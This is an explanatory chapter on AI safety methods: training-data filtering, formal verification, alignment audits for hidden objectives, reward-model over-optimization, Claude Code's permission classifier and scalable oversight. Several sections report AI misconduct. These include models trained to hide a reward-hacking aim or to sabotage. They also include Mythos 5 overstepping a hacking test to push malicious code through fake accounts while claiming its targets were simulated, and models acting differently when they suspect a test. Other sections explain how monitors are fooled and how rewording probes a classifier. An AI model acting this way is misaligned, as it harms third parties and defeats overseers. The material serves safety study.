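One way to limit what a model can reveal is to leave out information. If a fact is absent from everything a system receives, in training and in use, the system can reveal it only by inferring it, which is possible only within limits. For example, no one could work out a Wikipedia article from a wordless knowledge of physics. The same limit applies to systems with many parts, because a component cannot pass on information it does not have, even in messages that people cannot read.

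Drexler expected pressure for efficiency to favor narrow components. Developers can also strengthen that pressure by penalizing memory use, computing time and unintended effects during training, and they can set the penalties far above the market price of the resources. Drexler compares the result to a race car, which cannot carry a load of passengers because its designers optimized it for something else.

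Developers can also supply an ability from outside the system. A system with access to a good external chemistry service has little need to develop its own chemistry skills, and developers can see when it calls the service. Drexler gives the example of a system that organizes food production. Its requests about preparing and delivering food would be unremarkable, but a request about synthesizing nerve toxins for delivery in food might set off a warning.

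Drexler expected skills far from a system's task to be "reliably absent". A translation system, for example, would be unable to guide a vehicle. That is reasonable for a network trained only to translate, but not for the general models that companies now adapt to the task. These models are appealing partly because broad knowledge of the world improves translation (Section 21 of his report). A translator who knows how a pump works is more likely to choose the right word in a pump manual. Drexler argues that developers can keep such a system focused on its task without restricting what it knows. But then missing knowledge no longer protects against misuse. If the translation model has learned chemistry from its manuals, somebody can retrain it to use that knowledge for another purpose.

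Data filtering removes selected material before training. Bengio and colleagues consider it the safeguard that is currently hardest to strip from a model once its parameters are public. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested it by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data from which automatic filters had removed text related to biological threats. The filtered models did much worse on questions about such threats, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities.

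The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by training them on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, about as much text as 2,000 long books. This worked far less well than it did on models whose developers had tried to suppress the same knowledge after training. Suppression leaves much of the knowledge in a model's parameters, so a little further training can restore it, but a filtered model has to learn it from the beginning.

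In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens out of training data instead of whole documents, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Removing tokens did less damage to the abilities they wanted to keep than removing whole documents, and filtering worked better as models grew. For their largest models, filtering reduced medical ability about as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 7,000. The trend is encouraging, but these models were much smaller than commercial ones, so it does not establish how well the method works on frontier models.

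Filtering a model's training data cannot prevent it from using information it is given later. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, filtered models could use the missing information when it appeared in their prompt. An agent that can search the web might find this information online, so the developer has to limit what the agent can access as well as what it is trained on.

Filters also miss some dangerous data. If a thousandth of a ten-trillion-token data set is dangerous and a filter catches 99% of it, about 100 million dangerous tokens remain. A model may learn little from scattered fragments, but the developer has to test this. In the translation company's pipeline, agents collect new documents every night. One customer's chemistry manuals, or practice examples written by an unfiltered model, could reintroduce the removed knowledge, so the filter has to cover every later addition.

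Some abilities are hard to filter out of training data because no separate body of text teaches them. Attack software is written with ordinary programming skills, and a model good at finding bugs to fix can also find bugs to exploit. A developer could filter out descriptions of particular attacks, but removing the general skill would ruin the model's ability to program. Filtering therefore works much better for rare, specialized knowledge than for hacking or persuasion.

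### Proofs about neural networks

A proof could cover inputs that no tester has tried. A neural-network verifier takes a trained network, a range of inputs and a condition on the output. Like the property checkers that chip engineers use, it searches for either a proof that the condition holds for every input in the range or an input that violates it.

Take a tiny network with one input, *x*, between 0 and 1. It has two hidden units:

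*a* = max(0, 2*x* − 1)

*b* = max(0, 1 − *x*)

The output is *y* = *a* + *b*, and the task is to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.5. Each unit lies between 0 and 1, which proves only that *y* is at most 2. The verifier therefore splits the range in half:

- **For *x* from 0 to 0.5,** *a* is 0 and *b* is at most 1, so *y* is at most 1.
- **For *x* from 0.5 to 1,** *a* is at most 1 and *b* is at most 0.5, so *y* is at most 1.5.

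Together, the two cases cover every possible input, including the infinitely many that testing would miss. But each unit that can be either zero or positive may double the number of cases. 300 such units could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, far too many to check one by one, so verifiers rely on methods that rule out large groups of cases at once.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) applied such methods in *Reluplex* to networks with 300 hidden units that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. They proved, for example, that certain advice was correct over ranges of aircraft positions and speeds. Verifiers have since handled some image classifiers with more than 100 million parameters, but the properties they prove are much narrower. A typical proof shows that a classifier keeps the same label for one photograph even if every pixel changes by a tiny amount. It does not show that the label is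 right or apply to other photographs.

The proofs most relevant to language models concern much simpler systems. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The networks' only task was to pick the largest number in a short list, so the correct answer was easy to define. Nobody has a comparable definition of text that would help an attacker, and faster verification would not provide one.

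*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a broader use of proof. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a limit on probability, such as less than one chance in a million of overloading a power line. Nobody has to understand the network if the verifier checks each proposed action before the system carries it out.

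The common objection is that the world model and the specification are the hard part. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that a proof applies to a description of the world, and that nobody can describe people, biology or society accurately enough for the guarantees that matter most. To prove that a translation will do no harm, the company would need a model of what readers will do after reading it and a definition of harm that covers both a lost lawsuit and a misunderstood medicine label.

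Supporters can reply that developers could start in fields that have good models, such as electrical grids, and that AI could help people build models for other fields. The mathematical results of 2026 make part of this reply more credible, since agents can now write proofs far longer than people could. The same results also strengthen the objection, because people still have to check the definitions, as they do for Axiom's classification proof.

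The translation company can feasibly use a proof for the ordinary software around the model. Engineers could define exactly which files the service may read and which network addresses it may contact, then prove that the program controlling access enforces those rules whatever text the model produces. The proof would also cover tomorrow's model, as long as nobody changes the access program and the hardware and operating system behave as assumed. It would not limit what the model writes to customers.

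## Auditing a model for hidden objectives

Suppose the translation model slightly softens the obligations of one particular supplier. A lawyer could defend each sentence as a matter of style, so accuracy tests would probably miss the pattern. The model would also stay within every limit on its access and abilities. Finding this fault requires an alignment audit, an investigation of what a model tends to do and why. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits it has been given.

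If an audit finds nothing, either the model is sound or the auditors missed something. To learn how much auditors miss, Anthropic in 2025 gave a model a known fault and asked researchers to look for it when they did not know what the fault was.

### The 2025 auditing game

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues describe the experiment in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Developers often train language models using a reward model, a separate model that scores answers in place of human raters. Reward models have biases that a language model can learn to exploit during training. The planted aim was to do whatever reward models score highly, even when this makes the answer worse for the user.

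The researchers invented 52 biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They wrote documents that presented these biases as research findings and trained the model on those documents. Next they trained it to exploit all but a few of the biases in its answers. The model also exploited the remaining few, which it had encountered only in the documents. This is good evidence that it had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits. Finally, the researchers trained it to conceal the aim when asked about it.

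Four teams then had three days to investigate. Three could talk to the model, examine its parameters and search its training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, noticed odd behavior but did not find the aim behind it.

The documents about reward models were the most direct evidence. They connected habits that may seem unrelated to someone who only chats with the model, such as putting chocolate in a savory dish and recommending bottled water too often. Some researchers also used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to one subject. Features connected with reward models helped them work out what to look for in the training data.

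An outside auditor who can only send messages to a model is in the same position as the fourth team. That team's failure is weak evidence by itself, since its members may have been unlucky. Access to training data may also help less with a real model, because nobody writes documents that explain an accidental objective. Such an objective might come from a scoring error spread over thousands of training tasks, or from another model's output with nothing visibly wrong in it.

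### Agents as auditors

A three-day investigation is too slow for a company that replaces its model daily. The game is also hard to repeat, because people who know the answer cannot play again. Researchers can restart an AI agent from the same state as often as they like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes three agents that the company introduced in July 2025.

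One agent investigates freely, using conversation, searches of the training data and tools that examine the model's internal activity. Working alone on the model from the auditing game, it found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to stick to an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many of these agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

If ten agents worked independently, at least one would find the hidden objective about 75% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁰). The real gain is probably smaller, because agents tend to make the same mistakes and something must still identify the correct report among the wrong ones. Anthropic had also used this model while developing the agents, so the agents may do worse on an unfamiliar model.

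Another agent writes tests for a behavior that a researcher specifies. In 88% of runs, its tests could distinguish models with a planted behavior from models without it. The third agent holds hundreds of conversations at once to look for worrying behavior. It found seven of ten planted behaviors, but a person had to read the many suspicious conversations it collected. A commenter on Anthropic's post pointed out that the agents had missed deliberately poor research and code written only to pass known tests. Both behaviors would be especially damaging in an automated development pipeline.

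Researchers have since tested agents on many more models. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviors, ranging from flattery to secret loyalties, in four ways each to produce 56 models. Models trained not to confess with the stronger of two methods admitted their behavior in response to only about 1% to 2% of test questions. An agent then investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 audits, far more than human teams could carry out.

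The agent succeeded about 37% of the time using only conversation, and more than 50% of the time with the best tools. These tools have a second model write many varied prompts, then give the agent all the answers at once. For example, one model gave glowing feedback to Anthropic's researchers but behaved normally with everyone else. A tool got this model to write messages from imaginary users, some of whom said they worked at Anthropic. The agent recognized the behavior when it saw how the model answered those messages.

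The scoring was generous because the agent could submit up to ten guesses and needed only one to be right. A developer auditing a real model has no answer key and would have to investigate every guess.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that agents often failed to use good evidence. An agent would use an effective tool five or ten times, then return to ordinary conversation or follow a false lead. Sometimes it saw the hidden behavior but mistook it for an incidental habit. A tool that works well for a researcher may therefore add little to an automated audit.

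Models that learned their behavior from documents were much easier to audit than those that learned it from example conversations. The model in the 2025 game had learned much of its aim from documents, so it may have been easier to audit than a real model would be.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested the methods that Anthropic uses before a release. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that had been trained to sabotage the company, and wrongly flagged neither of two harmless ones. With only three saboteurs tested, the true detection rate could be as low as 37%, at 95% confidence. The saboteurs also had not been trained to hide what they did.

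### Whether audits keep up, and who checks the auditor

Agents can handle the volume of material that automated development produces. After Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. A person reading one a minute, day and night, would need more than 17 years to read them all.

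The scan found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. An earlier search, also by agents, had missed one of the four because it overlooked a set of transcripts. Anthropic discovered the omission while gathering material for METR's outside investigation. Finding all four suggests that the second scan was more thorough, but it is weak evidence about incidents of a different kind.

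Anthropic acknowledges that the audits before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as that of Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and had no permitted solution. Agents can run such a test thousands of times a day, but that speed did not help because somebody has to think of the test first. Anthropic has since added such an exercise.

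What a model writes can also mislead an automated monitor. Anthropic found that monitors reading the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they accepted its claims that the environment was simulated and nobody was at risk. Its newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behavior. A company that depends on one kind of monitor would not discover this weakness until it compared the results with those from another kind.

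Researchers can check an auditor by planting faults in a model, because they know what the faults are and can count how many the auditor misses. This check loses its value if agents train models against the same tests. Anthropic has had Claude autonomously train models to do better on public benchmarks that measure common alignment failures. A model might score higher because it behaves better or because it has learned the style of the benchmark. The company therefore needs some tests that neither the training agents nor the model has seen.

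### When a model recognizes the test

An audit predicts how a model will behave in use only if being audited doesn't change the model's behavior. AISI's October 2026 investigation of Mythos 5 illustrates how hard this has become to establish.

In July, AISI tested the model's hacking ability with internet access switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer never did, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

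Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed this attack in a simulation. During long tasks, a model periodically receives a summary of its earlier work. The researchers added as many as 16 clarifications to that summary, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued the attack in three of 25 runs.

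The researchers also stopped the task and asked the model about the attack directly. As they added clarifications, the model said more often that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. Its behavior did not change, so an auditor who only interviewed it would have been falsely reassured.

AISI then placed eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises to measure how common the behavior was. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

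| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Anthropic's models seem to have improved greatly since Mythos 5. But the newer models (Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5) also wrote much more often that they might be in an alignment test, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs.

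A low attack rate in AISI's tests could mean that better training has made the model attack less both in tests and in ordinary use, or that the model attacks less only when it recognizes a test. AISI can't tell which from the rate, because it can observe the model only in tests.

A small calculation illustrates how far apart the two explanations can be. Suppose a model suspects a test in a share *s* of runs and never attacks in those, but attacks with probability *a* in the rest. Testers will observe an attack rate of

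(1 − *s*) × *a*.

If they observe 1%, *a* is 1% if the model never suspects a test but 20% if it suspects one in 95% of runs, and *a* is the rate that matters once customers give the model real work.

Testers could look only at the runs in which the model expressed no suspicion of being tested, but there may be too few such runs. If the model expresses suspicion in 270 of 300 runs, 30 remain. By the rule of three, 30 runs without an attack are compatible with an attack rate of up to about 10%. The model may also have suspected a test in some of those 30 runs without writing it down.

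According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI says it cannot rule out that the models were cautious because they recognized the test. Anthropic's September analysis reported that, on an evaluation it had kept separate, additional alignment training made models less likely to twist evidence in favor of continuing a task. This is some evidence for Anthropic's view, so at least part of the improvement is probably real.

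Its size is much less certain, because measured attack rates evidently depend heavily on the exercise as well as the model. When Anthropic recreated the PyPI incident in a simulation, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. In AISI's exercises, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 attacked in 1% of runs or fewer.

Suspicion can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that concludes its victims are simulated may attack when it would otherwise hold back. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its tools were returning fabricated results, so its 32% is hard to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to take such attacks seriously, because Mythos 5 called its target simulated while attacking a real person. Mythos 5 often had poor reasons for thinking this. In 90% of its answers about the maintainer,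 it cited the project's file of instructions for Claude, but many human programmers keep such a file because they use Claude to write code.

The investigation also had a verification problem, because Opus 5 ran the simulated exercises and classified the results for every model, including itself.

### Reading internal activity

Testers would learn more if they could detect a suspicion that a model never writes down. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, could help them do this. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly pursued a full account of how its models work. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

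One reason is that written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Another reason is that incident investigations often depend on knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its internal activity into ordinary text, using a method it calls natural language autoencoders. An autoencoder compresses its input into a shorter form from which a network can rebuild the original. In this method, the shorter form is a description in words. Lindsey sees a growing need to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

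Results so far are too uneven for auditors to rely on internal evidence alone. When Anthropic examined the PyPI incident, this evidence only weakly suggested that Mythos 5 was less sure of being in a simulation than it claimed. In AuditBench, the best tool for questioning a model about its internal activity raised the success rate from 0% to 88% for one behavior in one group of models, but its answers were sometimes too general or noisy to help. A fluent description of internal activity can also be wrong, and researchers seldom have an independent record to check it against.

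### What a clean audit can establish

The teams in the auditing game knew there was something to find and could stop once they found it. Someone auditing a real model doesn't know when to stop, because the model may have no unwanted aim, or one that no available test reveals. It may also have a serious fault that isn't a hidden aim. Anthropic found no sign in its incidents that Claude had goals beyond its assigned task. The problem was how far Claude would go to complete the task, so a search for hidden aims might have found nothing wrong.

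Even a good record with planted aims leads to only a modest conclusion about a real model. Suppose 5% of a developer's models have a serious unwanted aim and its audit detects such an aim 42% of the time, as Anthropic's combined agents did. If the audit never raises a false alarm, the probability that a model has such an aim despite a clean result is

(0.05 × 0.58) / (0.05 × 0.58 + 0.95) ≈ 3%.

With a detection rate of 42%, the audit has reduced the risk of a hidden objective from 5% to 3%. A detection rate of 90% would have reduced it to about 0.5%. But a developer doesn't know the starting risk or the detection rate for real hidden objectives. The 5% is a guess, because nobody can count the objectives that every audit has missed, and the 42% comes from a single objective that researchers planted.

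The translation company could test its auditors the same way it would test its approvers, by occasionally giving them a model with a planted fault. The detection rate would only measure how often auditors find the kinds of fault that someone at the company had thought to plant.

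## Models that predict human approval

Code review, release approval and audits all depend on human judgments, and a fast pipeline needs more of them than people can supply. One response is to train an approval model on a limited number of human judgments. The model predicts whether people would approve of an output or action, and its predictions replace human judgments for everything else. An approval model could score a million translations overnight, but it would repeat any mistake it had learned across the whole set.

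### What an approval model would learn from

In section 22 of his 2019 report, Drexler suggests training such models largely on existing material. News, novels, advice columns and court records describe what people did and what others thought of it. Developers could also challenge the public to "fool the AI" with difficult cases, then train the model on the ones it got wrong.

Drexler would use the predictions as common-sense defaults, such as keeping the clause numbers when translating a contract. He would also use them as constraints to rule out plans people would object to, such as omitting a clause because it is hard to translate.

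Drexler adds that predicting whether people would approve of an event is different from predicting whether it will happen. An approval model can judge the consequences that a system foresees and intends, but may miss those that nobody foresaw. For example, the model can reject an agent's plan to raise its accuracy score by discarding difficult contracts. But it may approve a plan to delete an old glossary when the agent doesn't know that a hospital's translations still depend on it, because the plan looks like routine cleanup. He also thinks approval may be fairly easy to define for self-driving cars but intractable for tasks with broad effects on human affairs.

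He connects these models with approval-directed agents, which the researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2014. Such an agent takes the action it expects a human overseer to rate most highly, instead of pursuing a goal by whatever means work. It has no reason to follow a plan that the overseer would reject on reflection. But the overseer's judgment limits the agent. In chess, it would play the moves the overseer thinks are good, even if it could find better ones. It might also find moves that the overseer rates highly by mistake.

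### From choices to scores

People find it easier to choose between two outputs than to grade each one consistently. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used such choices to train a reward model, the kind of approval model that developers now use in training. The model gives every output a score *r*, and the difference between two scores determines the predicted probability that a person prefers A to B:

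P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))).

Suppose the model scores one translation 1.5 and another 0.5. The difference is 1, so it predicts a 73% probability that a linguist will choose the first. If the linguist chooses the second, training lowers the first score and raises the second. Once the difference has shrunk to 0.2, the predicted probability is 55%. Over thousands of choices, the model learns which features of a translation linguists tend to prefer.

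The scores only rank outputs, because adding 10 to both would not change the predicted probability that people prefer one output to the other. Even if two translations both omit a clause, one still ranks higher. A company that wants to set a pass mark needs people to judge separately which scores are good enough.

Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. With 700 comparisons per task, simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the tasks' true scoring rules. A simulated robot also learned to do backflips, for which nobody had a scoring rule, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. On Atari games, 5,500 comparisons gave mixed results. People judged less than 1% of what the agents did.

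A person could make each of these comparisons in three to five seconds. But a linguist might need 20 minutes to compare two translations of a long contract, so 5,500 such comparisons would take about 1,800 hours, most of a working year.

The researchers also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. In the table-tennis game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so the rallies became very long. The reward model had learned only part of what people wanted, and nobody was still judging the agent's play when it began to exploit what the model had missed.

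### Why prediction fails under pressure

A search for the highest-scoring output finds both good outputs and ones that the approval model overrates. The overrated outputs matter more as the search becomes more intensive. This problem is called over-optimization, and it is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as true quality. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's choices, then optimized a language model against the smaller models.

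They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the optimized model's outputs have moved from those of the original. With *d* as the square root of that divergence, true quality followed

R = *d*(α − β*d*)

for best-of-*n* sampling, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks one. For reinforcement learning, it followed

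R = *d*(α − β ln *d*).

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and its training data. In both formulas, quality rises and then falls. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

For best-of-*n*, the divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The table uses illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25.

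| Answers to choose from (*n*) | Distance (*d*) | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The peak is at *d* = α/(2β) = 2, or about 150 answers. Beyond roughly 24 million answers, the chosen answer would be worse on average than one picked at random, although its predicted score would still be rising.

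One question in the experiment was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The reward model gave its highest score to "A sponge" when there were ten answers, and to a description of a tornado when there were 100. The reward model's score for the top answer rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the true score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Individual questions do not follow the curve closely, and with 30,000 answers the top answer, about a pothole, was good again.

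Gao and colleagues distinguish two main causes. The first is random error in the scores. If this error varies as much as true quality does, an answer that scores two points above average is expected to be only one point better than average. Random error makes the gain smaller than predicted but does not make quality fall. They attribute the fall mostly to the second cause, answers unlike any in the training data. For example, longer answers may be better among those that people compared, so the reward model gives longer answers higher scores even where the extra length makes them worse.

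Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the fall in true quality, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A common safeguard, a penalty for moving away from the original model, had the same effect on true quality as stopping training early.

The experiment leaves out mistakes by the judges themselves. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. More comparisons by the same people from the same camera angle would not have corrected this.

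### What later work has changed

Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on people's choices. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall for these methods, so skipping the reward model does not solve the problem.

Fresh judgments help more. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of collecting comparisons of the latest model's answers, retraining the reward model and optimizing again. As in the 2022 experiment, a larger model replaced human judges. Over-optimization tended to decrease from round to round. Keeping the comparisons from every round worked much better than using only the newest ones. For most methods, the gains shrank after three rounds, and a little over-optimization remained after the fourth.

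Restarting from the original language model in each round was reliable but limited how far optimization could go. Models that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from early over-optimization, and a pipeline that builds each model on the last one runs the same risk.

More data of the old kind has a surprisingly small effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, conclude that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

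√(min{ln *M*, *K*}),

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Whichever term is smaller sets the limit. If comparisons are the limit, doubling the gain means quadrupling ln *M*. A developer with 1,000 comparisons would need 1,000⁴, or a trillion.

Their experiments, with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, fit this formula well. A formula that used ln *M* without the square root fit almost as well in several tests, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for the exact curve. The theory assumes that the developer picks the comparisons in advance, so it does not cover comparisons chosen in response to what the system has learned to exploit.

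The formula also shows when to stop. *K* should grow in step with ln *M*. For best-of-*n*, this means choosing among twice as many answers only after collecting about twice as many comparisons. This rule is hard to follow in an automated pipeline, because agents can multiply the number of candidate answers overnight while the linguists produce comparisons at the same rate.

### Permission checks in Claude Code

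Anthropic's Claude Code originally asked for the user's approval before running commands or changing files. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode that replaces most of these requests with a classifier, a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans.

Users approved 93% of prompts according to the March announcement, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests were probably harmless, but a predictor trained on these decisions could be right 97% of the time by approving every action. The classifier therefore uses written rules about what is dangerous and what counts as the user's permission.

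The agent can read files and edit them inside the project without a check. For most other actions, the classifier looks at the user's messages and the agent's proposed command. Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve a command. A fast first stage flags doubtful cases, and a slower second stage reasons about them.

In Anthropic's March tests, the two stages together blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff. They missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change has not agreed to let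 it overwrite the project's history.

For the August article, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who had already answered at least 50 requests refused it only about 5% of the time. The testers had nothing to lose in the test environment, so developers might take more care with their own systems. But the gap is very large, and refusals declined during a session, as one would expect if people stop reading the requests.

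When the firm Apollo Research attacked the classifier, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. In another commissioned test, none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent with planted instructions succeeded. This is weak evidence of how well the classifier works, because Anthropic's newest models resisted all but 0.09% of the attempts even with the permission checks switched off. All of these figures come from Anthropic or from firms working with it. The software developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic staff as saying that almost everyone there uses auto mode.

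When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user takes over the decisions, or the program stops if no user is present. This limit matters because an agent that keeps rewording a dangerous command is searching for the classifier's mistakes, much as best-of-*n* sampling searches for a reward model's mistakes. If each version had an independent 17% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of three would get through is 43%.

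The classifier should never approve certain actions, such as sending code or passwords outside the organization. To take such an action, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions.

### AI help for human judges

An approval model can only be as good as the judgments it learns from, and people may be unable to judge work that is beyond their abilities. Other AI systems could help them, for example through critique, in which a model lists the flaws it finds in an answer and the person checks them. It is much easier to confirm that a German reader would take "1,500" to mean one and a half than to notice the problem in a long contract. But when the model lists no flaws, the answer may still contain some that it missed.

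In debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Each model is meant to expose the other's false claims. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) cites earlier experiments in which exchanges with a stronger model could improve a judge's accuracy. It then studies how success depends on the gap in ability between overseer and opponent, using language models in both roles.

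Their four games were debate, the deduction game Mafia, finding hidden flaws in code, and a simulated escape from a company's control. They rated the models with Elo scores, which are also used in chess. Much like the preference formula, Elo turns a difference in ratings into a probability of winning. A player rated 400 points below their opponent wins about one time in eleven.

The researchers fitted curves relating general ability to skill in each game, then estimated how often a weaker system could oversee one 400 points stronger in general ability. Their estimates allow for intermediate steps, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every step has to succeed, so if each of three steps works 80% of the time, the whole chain works only 51% of the time.

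| Game | Estimated success of oversight at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Hidden flaws in code | 10.0% |
| Simulated escape | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest estimate, but a judge guessing at random would be right 50% of the time. The other estimates are low, and success generally falls further as the gap widens.

Engels and colleagues found that on three of four sets of debate questions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters gained little or no advantage. A developer might therefore gain more from improving the judge than it loses from facing a more persuasive model. The percentages are rough because the researchers extrapolated them from simple games in which they told models to deceive. The percentages also don't directly measure the performance of human judges, who may have more time and better evidence than the models did.

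### When a predictor may decide

A predictor can reasonably decide without human review when a mistake is easy to undo and the cases resemble those that people have judged. The translation company could let a predictor choose between two acceptable phrasings, or permit an agent to edit files that engineers can restore. The company should also keep the predictor's decisions out of the agents' training. If agents earn rewards for actions that the predictor permits, training will favor actions that it wrongly permits.

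For rare and serious errors, a predictor is more useful for choosing what people read. Suppose 200 of the day's 200,000 translations contain a serious error and the linguists can read 500. A random sample of 500 would contain, on average, one bad translation every two days. If half the bad translations are among the 500 with the lowest predicted scores, the linguists will find 100 a day by reading those 500.

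Linguists who read only the lowest-scoring translations would also miss errors in those that the predictor scores highly. They could instead read the 400 lowest-scoring translations and choose the other 100 at random. In a month they would expect to find about three serious errors in the random group, and any in a high-scoring translation would point to a kind of mistake that the predictor fails to detect.

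People should keep making the decisions that are hard to reverse, such as whether to release a model. *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, proposes that AI systems ask for approval before any consequential action, and that the person approving it understand the reasons for it, its benefits and its drawbacks. Claude Code's users came closer to this kind of informed approval when they reviewed whole plans. They rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests asking people fewer, broader questions.

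To keep a predictor accurate, people have to rate the latest system's outputs, especially those with the highest predicted scores, because over-optimization shows up there. They should not see the scores when they rate. The company can retrain the predictor on most of these new ratings along with the old ones, but it should keep some out of all training. If predicted approval keeps rising while these reserved ratings level off or fall, optimization has gone too far.

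Some judgments can only be made later. If a badly translated termination clause causes a dispute two years on, the company can correct its earlier approval in the training data, provided it still knows which translation and which model were involved.

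## Records of how a model was made

If a badly translated clause in a contract causes a dispute two years later, the translation company will have used more than 700 models by then. To correct the mistake at its source, staff need to know which model translated the contract, what data and code went into it (its provenance), and which earlier models it descends from (its lineage). Reading the training data may not be enough to find the cause, because a model can pick up a trait from data that show no sign of it.

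### Traits that pass through unrelated data

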